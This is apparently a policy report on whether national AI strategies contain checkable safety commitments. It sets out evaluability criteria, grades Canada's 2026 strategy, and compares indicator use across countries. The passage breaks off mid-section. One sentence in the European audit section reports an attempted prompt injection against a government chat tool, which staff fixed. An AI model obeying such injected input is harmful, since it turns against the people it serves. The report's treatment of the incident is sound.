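# Measurable safety commitments in national AI strategies

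## What is a national AI strategy, and what counts as a safety commitment?

A national AI strategy is a government document setting out the government's goals for artificial intelligence (AI) and the actions it intends to take. It normally does not have the force of law. Strategies usually cover research, skills, computing infrastructure and the use of AI in business and public services. Most also contain passages on ethical, safe or trustworthy AI, and some of those passages are promises. A safety commitment is a statement in a strategy that the government will do or achieve something to reduce harm from AI, oversee AI systems or manage their risks.

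### Origins, numbers and authors

Most accounts credit Canada with the first national strategy, in 2017. The federal government appointed CIFAR, a research institute, to develop and lead it, with 125 million Canadian dollars in funding, according to the *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy Impact Assessment Report*. The first of the four goals listed on CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page was to increase the number of outstanding AI researchers and skilled graduates. China and Finland followed within the year. The United States arguably had a strategy earlier. Singh and Shehu, in a 2023 report for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, point to the American research and development plan of 2016. Whether Canada came first depends on whether a plan for research alone counts as a strategy.

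Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for strategies from all 205 UN member and non-member states. They found that 95 countries had published a strategy by the end of 2025, up from 49 at the end of 2020, and another 30 were preparing one. Emerging economies produced more than half of the new strategies of 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But less than a third of developing countries have a strategy, according to a UN scientific panel cited by Media Rights Agenda in *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*.

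All these counts depend on how "national AI strategy" is defined. Faveri and Bhasin include only documents that deal strictly with AI and cover the whole country. The title doesn't matter, so "action plans" and "policy frameworks" can qualify. They exclude strategies for a single sector and digital strategies in which AI is one subject among several.

A ministry or a government digital agency usually writes the national AI strategy, though Canada gave the job to a research institute. In Brazil, the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovations wrote the strategy, as Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) describe in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. They find that the typical strategy opens with a diagnosis of the country's strengths and gaps in AI, then proposes actions under headings such as research, education, infrastructure,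 ethics and regulation. A science ministry can direct research money, but it may have much less say over the police, the hospitals or the data protection authority, and keeping a promise about safety often requires one of those bodies to act.

### Four forms

EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) is the fullest comparison of the forms that governments' AI plans take. EUROSAI is the European association of supreme audit institutions, which are countries' independent public auditors. For the audit, twelve of these institutions, led by Israel's, put the same questions to their governments between May 2024 and December 2025. The auditors distinguish four forms of plan.

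- A dedicated AI strategy has formal government approval and sets long-term goals, typically with a budget and bodies responsible for delivery. Estonia, France, Italy, Poland, Romania and Switzerland have one, and Albania is drafting one.
- A broader digital strategy treats AI as one technology among many, alongside broadband or online public services. Latvia, North Macedonia and Slovakia work this way.
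- Standalone initiatives are separate programmes, often resting on government resolutions that give particular tasks to particular ministries. Israel is the example.
- A drafted but unapproved strategy exists on paper only. Lithuania reported drafting one in 2019 that its government never approved.

The form of a national AI strategy determines where to look for safety commitments and how much weight to give them. In Latvia, any safety commitment will be in a document mainly about digitalisation. In Israel, it may be in a resolution addressed to one ministry, which can be more precise than a strategy because it instructs someone to act. Lithuania's 2019 draft never became government policy, so nobody can fairly accuse the government of breaking a promise made in it. Switzerland is a federal country whose strategy is the work of the Federal Administration, and the auditors warn that a federal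 plan does not automatically extend to regional authorities.

### How a strategy differs from a law, a declaration and a pledge

Governments and companies make promises about AI in several other kinds of text. Stanford HAI's chronology of 2025 includes an example of each.

A national AI strategy sets out what one government intends to do itself, and a later government can drop it without permission from a court or another state. America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, is an example. A law, by contrast, creates duties that regulators and courts can enforce, such as the European Union's AI Act, whose first bans on particular uses of AI took effect in February 2025. An international declaration is a joint political statement by several states. Sixty countries signed one on inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris that same month, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined.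 A voluntary pledge is a company's promise about its own conduct. Companies can make such promises by signing the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025.

A non-binding strategy can exist alongside binding rules or prepare for them. The White House released its action plan with three executive orders, which do bind federal agencies. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the strategies of about 13 African countries as soft law, meaning guidance without legal force. It describes the African Union's continental strategy as non-binding groundwork for a possible binding instrument. Nigeria has had a strategy and a separate set of AI bills before its House of Representatives, one of which includes penalties.

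A government whose AI strategy contains no firm safety commitments may still have acted on safety in other ways. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile the *Government AI Readiness Index* for the consultancy Oxford Insights, note that some governments choose a legal framework where others use soft law for similar ends. Whether safety commitments are better placed in statute is a separate question.

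### What "safety" covers

"Safety" has no settled meaning across strategies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, is a useful reference point. It surveys the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and divides the risks into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks.

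Malfunctions are cases in which a system fails or operates outside its intended limits. The summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives misleading information as an example. Malicious use means deliberately using AI to do harm. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* lists scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without the subject's consent. More serious examples are cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Systemic risks are wider social harms, such as labour market disruption or a loss of human autonomy, that arise when many people and firms use AI.

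Many governments now also discuss risks from the most capable systems, often called "frontier AI". These risks overlap with the other types, since a very capable model can malfunction and criminals can misuse it. They differ in their possible severity and in their uncertainty, as some of the harms are already visible and others remain conjecture. The gravest is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* shows loss of control classified as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. A promise to "address AI malfunctions" could therefore refer to a faulty chatbot at the tax office or to losing control of an advanced system.

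Other official lists are wider still. The African Union's strategy, as Okolo and Raji describe it, includes environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias and breaches of data protection, structural risks such as unemployment and unequal access to AI, and risks to African values, including the erosion of indigenous knowledge. Under this definition, electronic waste and data centres' water use count as AI risks. The continent's long experience of pollution from foreign-owned extraction is a good reason to include them. But when definitions differ this much, two governments can both promise to "reduce AI risk" and have almost no activity in common, and an evaluator who applies one definition to both will misjudge at least one of them.

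### Ethics, trust and security

Safety also overlaps with related terms. Faveri and Bhasin coded the contents of 74 English-language strategies, counting an updated strategy as a separate document. The principle of ethical AI use appears in 68 of them, commonly with privacy, transparency and trust. Human rights appear as a goal in 23 and national security in 15. The coding scheme had no category for AI safety frameworks, which Faveri and Bhasin list among the emerging elements that future studies could add. The documents' age probably explains some of this, since 51 date from 2022 or earlier, when few officials had any experience of the chatbots that have since shaped the debate. Faveri and Bhasin observe that newer plans give safety frameworks more weight.

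Ethics and safety overlap, but a system that is fair, private and well explained can still fail dangerously, and a reliable system can serve an unjust purpose. Trust differs from both because it describes what the public believes, so a publicity campaign can raise trust without making the systems any less risky.

"Security" has at least three meanings in this literature. The European auditors mostly use it to mean protecting AI systems and their data against attack or leakage. It can also mean national security. In Brazil's strategy, the heading "Public Security" covers the authorities' use of AI to keep order, which some readers would class as a source of risk. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose AI principles many governments cite, puts "robustness, security and safety" into a single principle. A government can endorse that principle in full without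 specifying which of the three it intends to act on.

Two more kinds of promise count as safety commitments even when the word "safety" does not appear. An oversight commitment concerns who monitors AI systems and with what powers, such as through a regulator, a register, or an inspection before a system goes into use. According to EUROSAI, Romania is promoting a public catalogue of the AI applications that its administration uses. The catalogue does not make any system safer on its own, but without something like it, journalists and auditors cannot know which systems to ask about. A risk-management commitment concerns procedure, such as requiring ministries to assess possible harms before they buy a system and to record what they did about them.

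### From principle to indicator

Policy texts move from general to specific in steps, and many safety passages never reach the most specific ones. Faveri and Bhasin distinguish principles (the values that should hold throughout), goals (what a policy is meant to accomplish) and approaches (how it is meant to accomplish them). A commitment is an approach or result that the government has bound itself to, at least politically. An indicator is a defined quantity or observable fact used to track progress.

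An invented case shows the whole sequence. Suppose a social affairs ministry uses 20 AI systems to help decide benefit claims.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Principle | AI in public services should be safe. |
| Goal | Fewer people lose benefits through an AI error. |
| Commitment | By the end of 2028 the ministry will test every AI system it uses on claims. |
| Indicator | The number of these systems that have gone through a test. |
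| Baseline (the indicator's value when the government makes the promise) | 4 of 20 |
| Target (the value it should reach by a stated date) | 20 of 20 by the end of 2028 |
| Output (what the government produces directly) | Completed tests |
| Outcome (the change in the world that should follow) | Fewer wrongful refusals |

The last two terms, outputs and outcomes, are the most difficult. The OECD's evaluation glossary, which appeared in Japan as *評価関連用語* (2003), defines outputs as the products, goods and services that result from an intervention, and outcomes as the "likely or achieved short-term and medium-term effects of an intervention's outputs". The OECD wrote these definitions for development aid, but it now recommends the *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* for any field of public policy.

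In the invented case, the ministry could test all 20 systems on time and see no fall in wrongful refusals because the tests looked for the wrong faults. Refusals could also fall for a reason unrelated to the tests, such as a simpler application form. An indicator can track either the output or the outcome, and a government that reports only the number of tests gives useful information about its activity but doesn't show whether the outcome improved. A delivery commitment is a promise that outsiders can check as done or not done by a date. An outcome commitment specifies a measurable change, with an indicator, baseline, target, date and data source. A sentence such as "the government will promote safe AI" is only an aspiration, because it is too vague for anyone to establish whether the government fulfilled it.

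### Why it matters whether anyone can check

Singh and Shehu call national AI plans "often 'performative'" and describe them as declarations to the international community as much as statements of national priorities. Stanford HAI, which counts published strategies, warns that they show "policy intent rather than actual progress". The promises can still have value, but these are reasons not to treat them as evidence that governments have acted.

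A strategy normally has no legal force, so citizens cannot go to court over a broken promise in it. The pressure to keep promises has to come from members of parliament, auditors, journalists and, in the end, voters. *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (OECD and Islamic Development Bank, 2024) adjusts several definitions to suit such people, including affected communities that use monitoring and evaluation to hold decision makers to account. They need commitments definite enough to check. If a minister has promised 20 tested systems by the end of 2028 and the ministry has tested 11, an opposition member can ask about the other nine. With a promise to "ensure safe and trustworthy AI", the minister can cite any conference or leaflet as fulfilment, and neither parliament, the press nor voters can show that the government broke its word.

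## What makes a commitment possible to evaluate?

Evaluators of public programmes were dealing with uncheckable promises decades before any government wrote an AI strategy. They have developed several standards for judging whether a promise can be checked. These standards come from development aid, corporate management, public audit and education, and they conflict on some points.

### Evaluability assessment

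In the 1970s Joseph Wholey, an American evaluation researcher, examined why so many evaluations of US public programmes found no effect. Rick Davies recounts in *Planning Evaluability Assessments*, a 2013 review for DFID, then Britain's aid ministry, that the problem was often the programme itself. Some programmes had never fully started, while others had goals that existed only on paper or that the people involved disagreed on. Wholey's remedy was the evaluability assessment, a short study of whether a programme is ready to be evaluated, done before anyone pays for a full evaluation. What Works Scotland, a research centre on public services, says the aim is to reduce the waste from evaluating programmes too weak to produce measurable change.

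Davies collected 133 documents on evaluability assessment and found that most aid agencies accept the OECD's definition of evaluability as the extent to which an activity "can be evaluated in a reliable and credible fashion". The agencies use the word in two ways. Evaluability in principle depends on whether the activity's design has clear goals and sensible steps towards them. Evaluability in practice depends on whether the data exist and whether anyone has the means to collect them. A promise to halve the errors that AI systems make in benefit decisions is evaluable in principle, but not in practice if the ministry keeps no record of errors.

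Davies merged the agencies' question lists into one long checklist with three parts. On design, assessors ask whether the text identifies the intended outcomes and whether two observers using the same indicator would get the same answer. On information, they ask whether a baseline exists and whether there are enough staff and money to keep collecting data. The third part covers the setting, including who wants an evaluation and whether they could cope with bad news.

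Agencies have applied the method to strategic plans and legislation as well as to single projects, so a national AI strategy is a reasonable subject for it. The desk-based assessments that DFID commissioned took about five days each and cost £4,000 on average, which a parliamentary committee or a campaign group could afford. Aid agencies' assessors can usually ask for project files and interview staff, but a journalist checking a government's AI strategy has only what the government publishes or releases in response to a freedom of information request.

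### The results chain and SMART objectives

Evaluators commonly describe a programme as a results chain, which runs from inputs through activities, outputs and outcomes to impact. For a public body that tests AI models, the inputs might be money and staff, the activity would be testing, and the outputs would be published reports. The outcome would be developers fixing the faults in those reports, and the impact, or long-term effect on people's lives, would be fewer people harmed. The later stages matter more to the public, but the government has less control over them. Evaluators can use the chain to identify which stage a promise covers. For example, "We will spend 50 million" is a promise about an input, so the government could keep it without testing any models.

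George Doran, an American corporate planner, proposed SMART in 1981 as a rule for writing objectives. The letters stood for specific, measurable, assignable, realistic and time-related. Many later versions use A for achievable and R for relevant, and so no longer require that someone in particular do the work. For evaluating strategy commitments, SMART adds a deadline. Aid evaluators can nearly take one for granted because an aid project has an end date, but a commitment in a strategy may have none.

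The SMART criteria do not require a commitment to state a baseline. "Sixty percent of ministries will have an AI risk officer by 2030" meets every criterion, even if 59 percent already have one. The criteria also do not require evidence that outsiders can obtain, because Doran was writing for managers, who can check their own firm's records.

### Six characteristics of a national strategy

The standard closest to the present subject comes from the US General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, now called the Government Accountability Office. After the attacks of September 2001 the Bush administration published seven national strategies concerned wholly or partly with terrorism. Yim (2004), in *Combating Terrorism*, set out six characteristics that a national strategy should have and reported how the seven compared:

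- **Purpose, scope and methodology**: why the government wrote the strategy, what it covers and how the authors went about it.
- **Problem definition and risk assessment**: the problems and threats that the strategy addresses.
- **Goals, subordinate objectives, activities and performance measures**: what the government wants to achieve and by what steps, with priorities and milestones.
- **Resources, investments and risk management**: what the strategy will cost, where the money will come from and where it should go.
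- **Organizational roles, responsibilities and coordination**: who will do the work and who will oversee it.
- **Integration and implementation**: how the strategy fits with other strategies and with the plans of the bodies that must carry it out.

All seven strategies had goals and activities, but they generally lacked priorities, milestones and performance measures. None included an estimate of its cost. Two often assigned tasks to "the United States" without naming an agency. There were exceptions. For example, the money laundering strategy gave the Treasury and Justice departments until April 2003 to study how terrorist groups could use the internet to raise money, so Congress could check whether they had done it.

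GAO treats responsibility and money as parts of a sound strategy, while SMART in its usual form omits both. GAO's test is more lenient than it looks, though, because the auditors gave a strategy full credit on a characteristic if the text covered every element, even without detail. They also acknowledged that no accepted standard for national strategies existed and that they had used their own judgement to compile one.

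Yim did not expect every strategy to be equally detailed. A top-level strategy can leave specifics to lower-level plans, and two presidential directives issued in December 2003 supplied some of the missing milestones and responsibilities. Anyone assessing an AI strategy should look for an action plan before concluding that a commitment has no deadline.

### Audit criteria and standards for evaluators

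Performance auditors examine whether a government body works economically, efficiently and effectively, and they need criteria to judge it against. The international standards for public auditors allow them to take criteria from laws, official targets, professional standards or good practice, and advise them to discuss the choice with the body under audit. If a government promises only "safe AI", an auditor can therefore take criteria from elsewhere, such as a published standard for managing AI risks, and report how far the ministry falls short of them. A member of the public can make the same comparison, but the minister can reply that the government never promised to meet that standard.

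The *Program Evaluation Standards*, from a joint committee of North American professional associations, apply to evaluations, not to the programmes being evaluated. The 2011 edition has five headings: utility, feasibility, propriety, accuracy and evaluation accountability. Even a measurable promise can lead to a useless or improper evaluation. To count wrongful refusals of benefits, for instance, somebody has to read the files of claimants, who have a right to privacy. The standards offer little help with wording a promise, so they contribute less than the others to the checklist below.

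### Where the standards conflict

Guidance differs on how much to settle in advance. The SMART criteria require precision from the start. Davies points out in the DFID review that where several partners share decisions, they may have to discover their objectives as they go, a description that fits AI policy. GAO prefers to set the result and the date but leave the responsible bodies some freedom over the method, which seems a sensible compromise. It also suggested that where good measures do not exist, a strategy could include a plan to develop them.

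Evaluators also differ over whether evaluation requires numbers. The Inter-American Development Bank defines evaluability by whether a project can demonstrate its results in measurable terms. Davies treats a low score as a sign that a programme is hard but not impossible to evaluate, because evaluators have other methods for programmes with fuzzy goals. Davies is surely right about evaluation in general. A researcher with enough time could write a good study of whether a government's "promotion of trustworthy AI" helped anyone. But checking whether a government kept a commitment is a narrower task than judging whether its policy was useful, and it requires the commitment to be worded more precisely.

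Davies recommends scoring projects by adding up the answers, with explicit weights, so that assessors can compare them, but advises against setting a minimum score without very good grounds. A total can mislead when applied to promises in a strategy, because a commitment with a named body, a budget, an indicator and a target would score well even without a date, yet it would never fall due. The approach in BetterEvaluation's online guide, *Evaluability assessment*, suits promises better because assessors first identify any "obstacle" problems that they must remove before making other progress, and only then weigh the rest.

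### Eight questions

The checklist below is this report's own combination of elements from the standards above, and no evaluation body has adopted or tested it. The deadline comes from SMART, the responsible body and the resources from GAO, and the baseline from evaluability assessment. The requirement for public evidence adapts evaluability in practice to people without access to government files.

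| Question | Delivery commitment | Outcome commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text define an action or result? | Required | Required |
| Does it name a responsible body? | Recorded | Recorded |
| Is there a deadline? | Required | Required |
| Is there an indicator? | Not needed | Required |
| Is there a baseline? | Not needed | Required |
| Is there a target? | Not needed | Required |
| Can the public obtain the evidence? | Required | Required |
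| Has the government assigned money or staff? | Recorded | Recorded |

A safety statement that meets neither set of requirements is graded "aspiration". That is harsh on a promise that lacks only a date, but without a date nobody can say that the government broke the promise, since the minister can always reply that the work continues. Keeping the eight answers beside the grade shows which statements came close to meeting the requirements.

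Whether a commitment names a responsible body or resources does not affect its grade, because outsiders can check a promise without either. If a government promises an AI safety institute by June 2027, anyone can see in July whether it exists. A named body still matters for accountability, because parliament then knows whom to summon. Money and staff are some evidence that the government means to keep its promise.

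The agencies' own lists have between 18 and 29 questions, but a list of eight may lose less than one would expect. In an assessment of 28 democracy and human rights projects for Sweden's aid agency, two of the 13 criteria together identified 86 percent of the most evaluable projects, according to the DFID review. The review also includes a Dutch evaluator's reasons why two thirds of the evaluations of certain aid programmes were unusable, including vague objectives, unclear indicators and missing baselines. Asking the eight questions would reveal all three problems.

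The grade does not measure a commitment's merit. Davies notes that a clear and testable plan can still be a bad one. A government's promise to publish a leaflet on AI safety by March is a good delivery commitment, even if the leaflet achieves little. Careful readers may also disagree about whether an action is "defined". One group of researchers who tried to apply Wholey's framework found no guidance in the literature on how much evidence is enough to count a condition as met.

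### Canada's adoption target

Canada published a new strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. Its best-known numerical commitment is to raise business adoption of AI "from 12% today to 60% by 2034" (Government of Canada, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). This commitment is a good test case because it is about as precise as national strategies get. The prime minister's press release put the starting point at just over 12 percent, according to Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026).

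Closing the gap of 48 percentage points at a steady rate from 2026 to 2034 would require a rise of 6 points a year, reaching 36 percent in 2030. The government set no interim target, so 36 percent is only a rough guide to whether the country is on course.

The baseline comes from Statistics Canada's survey of business conditions. *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2025) reports that 12.2 percent of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous 12 months. Statistics Canada invited a random sample of 21,357 businesses, and 9,103 replied. This is a proper indicator with a published definition and method. But the businesses answered in April and early May 2025, so the "12% today" figure was already more than a year old at the launch. Dating the baseline correctly changes the slope of the straight line to 5.3 percentage points a year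 and its 2030 value to about 39 percent.

The wording is a bigger problem than the date because it would let a future government choose the most flattering of several measures. Elsewhere in the strategy, the ambition is that 60 percent of businesses "will have adopted AI tools" by 2034. A firm that tried a chatbot in 2029 and gave it up has arguably adopted an AI tool, though it would not count in a survey about the past 12 months. The choice of measure could make a very large difference. Nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized firms have experimented with generative AI, according to the Government of Canada, but only about 8 percent of such firms have adopted AI on its stricter measure. Among workers, 30 percent used generative AI at work by mid-2025, according to a Statistics Canada survey described in the Business Council of Alberta's *Canadians are increasingly using AI on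 the job* (2026).

The data source may change too. Statistics Canada plans to publish new business statistics on AI from 2027, under a programme called TechStat. If the new questions differ from the old ones, the 12.2 percent will no longer be a valid starting point. The government could prevent both problems with one sentence naming the survey question it will use to judge whether it has met the target.

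The target can still be evaluated because it has a result, a deadline, an indicator, a baseline, a target value and public data. It also has funding, including 500 million Canadian dollars in financing for smaller firms and another 500 million for regional programmes. But it doesn't name a responsible body. The strategy's promises nearly always give the actor as "Canada", much as the strategies that GAO criticised gave it as "the United States".

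The AI adoption target is an outcome commitment but not a safety commitment, and a high adoption rate is not obviously good in itself. *We Should Not Care So Much About AI Adoption Rates* (2026), an editorial from the Canadian Science Policy Centre, describes the target as "made for the headlines".

### A safety sentence from the same strategy

The launch announcement by the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) puts trust first among three guiding principles, and protecting Canadians is the first of the strategy's six pillars. One of the firmer promises under that pillar is to invest 50 million dollars in the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a public body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The money is meant to expand the institute's ability to track emerging risks, advance technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models".

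This promise is graded as an aspiration because it lacks most of the features that count towards the grade. It has a body and a budget, but these do not count. It sets no date by which the institute must have done anything, and no period over which the government will spend the money. "Expand the capabilities" has no defined end point, and "transparent" suggests publication but does not promise it. The text would be consistent with either two or two hundred evaluations in ten years.

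The fault is easy to fix, as this invented version shows: "By 31 December 2028 the Canadian AI Safety Institute will test at least 12 of the general-purpose AI models most used in Canada and publish its methods and findings for each, using the 50 million dollars in this strategy." The number 12 is arbitrary, and the institute's staff would know better how many models they could test. The phrase "most used in Canada" matters more than the number, because without it the institute could meet the target by testing a dozen small models that hardly anyone uses.

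| Question | Adoption target | Safety institute, as published | Safety institute, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined action or result | Yes, though the wording varies | Partly | Yes |
| Responsible body | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline | 2034 | No | End of 2028 |
| Indicator | Share of businesses using AI | No | Number of models tested |
| Baseline | 12.2 percent, spring 2025 | No | Not needed |
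| Target | 60 percent | No | 12 |
| Public evidence | Yes, official survey | Unclear | Yes, published reports |
| Money or staff | Yes | 50 million dollars | 50 million dollars |
| Grade | Outcome commitment | Aspiration | Delivery commitment |

Turning the sentence into an outcome commitment would be harder. The government might promise that by 2030 developers will fix, within 90 days, 80 percent of the serious faults the institute reports to them. That target needs a baseline, which takes at least a year of testing and record-keeping, so it would be more honest to promise first to publish the baseline by a certain date. Even then, the figure might not measure safety.

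Journalists noticed the same gap without a checklist. Global News mentioned the missing timelines in its headline, *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. Ha (2026) reported on the launch for Canadian television in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*.

### Meeting a target does not show that the policy worked

A week after the launch, Statistics Canada released its next survey results in *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). The share of businesses using AI had risen to 19.2 percent, 7 points above the baseline and about a seventh of the way to the target. The survey had closed on 6 May, four weeks before the government published the strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused the rise. Earlier federal programmes may have contributed, but AI tools were also getting better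 and cheaper everywhere.

If the share of Canadian businesses using AI kept growing by 7 percentage points a year, it would pass 60 percent in 2032 without any new policy. That growth may well not continue, since 40 percent of businesses in the same survey regarded AI as not relevant to them. If that figure held, all the remaining businesses would have to use AI to reach the target. The result in 2034 will therefore show whether Canada reached 60 percent, but very little about whether the programmes were worth the money.

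To find out whether a policy caused a change, an evaluator needs an estimate of what would have happened without it. Davies's checklist in the DFID review includes questions about a control group for this reason. If the regional programmes in Canada's plan have more applicants than money, an evaluator could compare firms that narrowly won support with firms that narrowly missed it. The result would apply only to those programmes. The whole strategy covers every business in the country, so it leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Other countries are a poor substitute because most of those that resemble Canada have their own AI strategies.

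Judging a policy by safety outcomes can also make it look like a failure when it helped. Suppose a government promises to cut losses from AI-enabled fraud by a fifth, but losses rise by a tenth because criminals have better tools. The government has missed its target, yet losses might have doubled without its policy. Delivery commitments largely avoid this problem. If the institute publishes 12 test reports by the end of 2028, it is clear who produced them.

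## How many strategies use indicators, and do any of them concern safety?

Canada's 2026 strategy has a numerical target for business adoption of AI but no indicator for its safety institute. Comparisons across countries show a similar imbalance. In one comparison, which checked national strategies against a list of indicators, five of 12 countries used indicators systematically. Those indicators tracked research, skills, business and infrastructure, and none measured harm from AI. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, partly because the researchers were not looking for safety indicators.

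### Five countries out of twelve

Pelissari and colleagues wanted indicators for monitoring Brazil's strategy. They began with 56 from the Center for Management and Strategic Studies, a Brazilian research body affiliated with the science ministry, and searched for each one in other countries' strategies. They picked 13 countries for their leadership in AI, region or similarity to Brazil. South Africa had no formal strategy at the time, which left 12.

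| Use of indicators | Countries |
|---|---|
| Systematic | Argentina, Canada, Germany, Mexico, South Korea |
| Not yet, but planned | France, India, United Kingdom |
| Neither | Australia, Chile, China, United States |

The boundaries between these groups are uncertain. Under the method, a strategy stands out if its number of indicators exceeds a threshold, but Pelissari and colleagues do not give the threshold they used. Chile is in the bottom group even though its strategy has a few indicators, most of them international. For France, India and the United States, the researchers also counted matches with actions or goals for which somebody could "envision" an indicator, a generous standard. Their text puts nine countries in the top two groups combined, but their list has eight.

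A strategy can have many indicators and still be hard to check. Argentina's 2019 plan has 43 specific objectives, 79 actions and more than 70 indicators, but gives no data source for any of the indicators. To check the number of interdisciplinary AI laboratories and research groups, for example, a journalist would have to decide what counts as interdisciplinary and then find someone who had counted them. Australia's 2021 plan has no clear indicators, but its short-term measures come with budgets and schedules, so some of them may well qualify as delivery commitments, which need a date rather than an indicator. The figure of five out of 12 is therefore a poor estimate of how many strategies outsiders can check.

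A larger sample is available for workforce skills. *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (Bendob, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Shi of 50 national strategies, which found that only 13 countries made skills a priority with clear objectives and measures. Skills are among the easiest things in a strategy to count, since universities already record their graduates, so safety probably does no better.

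### What the indicators measure

Most of the 56 Brazilian indicators had few matches or none. Pelissari and colleagues kept the nine most common and added 21 from the five strategies with systematic indicators. The final list of 30 breaks down as follows.

| Subject | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Business and adoption | 5 | Companies using AI |
| Research | 5 | AI patents |
| Training | 5 | Postgraduate programmes in AI-related fields |
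| Centres and shared infrastructure | 5 | Large high-performance computing centres |
| Public debate and regulation | 4 | Public sentiment about AI |
| Investment | 3 | Public investment in AI research and development |
| Jobs and recruitment | 2 | AI experts recruited or brought home |
| International standing | 1 | Competitiveness in AI technology |

No indicator on this list measures accidents, wrongful decisions or complaints, and none counts tests or inspections of AI systems. Three are loosely related to safety. The first, public sentiment, measures trust. The second counts secure platforms for sharing data, though the purpose of Argentina's version is to encourage the development of AI. The third, "ethical pillars in AI", has no unit, so it is unclear whether it calls for a count or a yes-or-no answer.

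The original 56 contain little more on safety. The word "safe" occurs once, in an indicator about schoolteachers who cover safe and responsible use of the internet. Public safety appears as a sector in which to track AI adoption.

Pelissari and colleagues then matched the 30 indicators to the nine headings of Brazil's strategy. Five indicators fall under "Legislation, Regulation and Ethical Use". Four of them are the number of companies using AI, the number of AI startups, the investment in startups and smaller firms, and the number of companies with research departments working on AI. The fifth is ethical pillars. Brazil could therefore report several years of progress under this heading because more startups had opened. This can happen when a government has to monitor an ethics chapter with the statistics it can find.

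Yet Brazil's strategy contains the start of a real safety indicator. One of its actions is to make ethical AI a technical requirement in public tenders. Its example is that facial recognition systems bought by public agencies should have a false positive rate "below a certain threshold", but it does not specify the threshold. A false positive here means the system matches a person's face to somebody else's identity, which in police work can lead to a wrongful arrest. With a specified threshold, a date and published test results, this would be a better safety indicator than anything on the list of 30.

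The list omits safety because of how the researchers built it. They started from statistics on science, technology and innovation, which largely left safety out. They then read five strategies for missing indicators and added none on safety, which is better evidence that those strategies had none. But they selected the additions for impact and relevance, so they may have left out a safety indicator that seemed marginal to them.

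### Safety goals in the European audit

EUROSAI's more recent parallel audit, published in March 2026, covers what governments do as well as what they write. Seven of 11 countries had goals on governance, trust and regulation, such as legal frameworks and oversight bodies for safe and ethical AI. Nine had goals on skills and eight on adoption.

The auditors give examples of indicators for some of these goals. For skills, they list AI graduates, training participants and national talent targets. For adoption, they list reductions in manual work, adoption rates among smaller firms and the number of government services that use AI. They give no example for governance and trust. This suggests, but doesn't show, that such indicators are scarce, because the auditors also give none for research and innovation, where publications and patents are easy to count. They describe specific indicators as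 common, "often with numeric targets", but don't report how many strategies have them.

The audit's questions about practice are more informative. The auditors report percentages, which the table converts into numbers of countries.

| Does the country have ... | Yes | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| a clearly defined AI budget? | 5 | 11 |
| published AI guidelines for government? | 5 | 10 |
| guidance on bias, discrimination and privacy? | 6 | 8 |
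| a required bias audit before a public AI system goes into use? | 2 | 9 |
| mandatory cybersecurity protocols and training for AI staff? | 3 | 10 |
| a survey of AI use across government sectors? | 5 | 10 |

The contrast between the third and fourth rows matters most. A bias audit checks whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others. A government that requires one could report each year how many of its systems had passed, but guidance on bias produces no such record. The auditors' figures support their conclusion that ethics often remains "a principles-level commitment without consistent, testable assurance".

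The last row shows that half of the responding governments had not surveyed their use of AI. A government needs a count of its AI systems to measure progress on a promise to test all of them.

AI spending is also hard to trace. Six of the 11 countries had no separate budget for it, and it was often included in larger budgets for digital services or scattered across ministries. Where countries did report a breakdown, computing capacity frequently took the largest share, 49 percent in one case, while regulation and governance were typically among the smaller items. In most of these countries, an outsider could not find out how much the government spends on AI safety or whether the amount is rising.

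The auditors also asked how governments judge their own AI projects. Only 44 percent had any mechanism for assessing results. Six governments named the indicators they use. Five measured productivity or the use of staff and money, two measured accuracy or error rates, and one measured security. Error rates are the closest thing to a safety indicator in the audit. But they apply to individual projects, and a ministry could track them without the national strategy mentioning them.

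One question did ask for a count of harmful events, and five of six respondents reported no cybersecurity incidents in the past year. The sixth reported one case, in which a chat tool had a weakness that could have put it out of service and somebody attempted a prompt injection, an input written to make the model ignore its instructions. The tool was not yet in live use, and staff fixed the problem. The reports of no incidents may mean that the systems were secure or that nobody noticed the attacks. The second explanation is hard to rule out because only three of ten governments had mandatory protocols and training.

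### Ethical aims and the means to achieve them

A strategy may lack safety indicators because it contains no safety measures to track. In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) asked whether each goal in a strategy connects to a policy instrument, meaning a measure such as funding, regulation or training. Two coders scored every pair of goal and instrument. A pair scored 1 if both merely appeared in the same strategy, 2 if the text implied a connection and 3 if it explained how the instrument would serve the goal.

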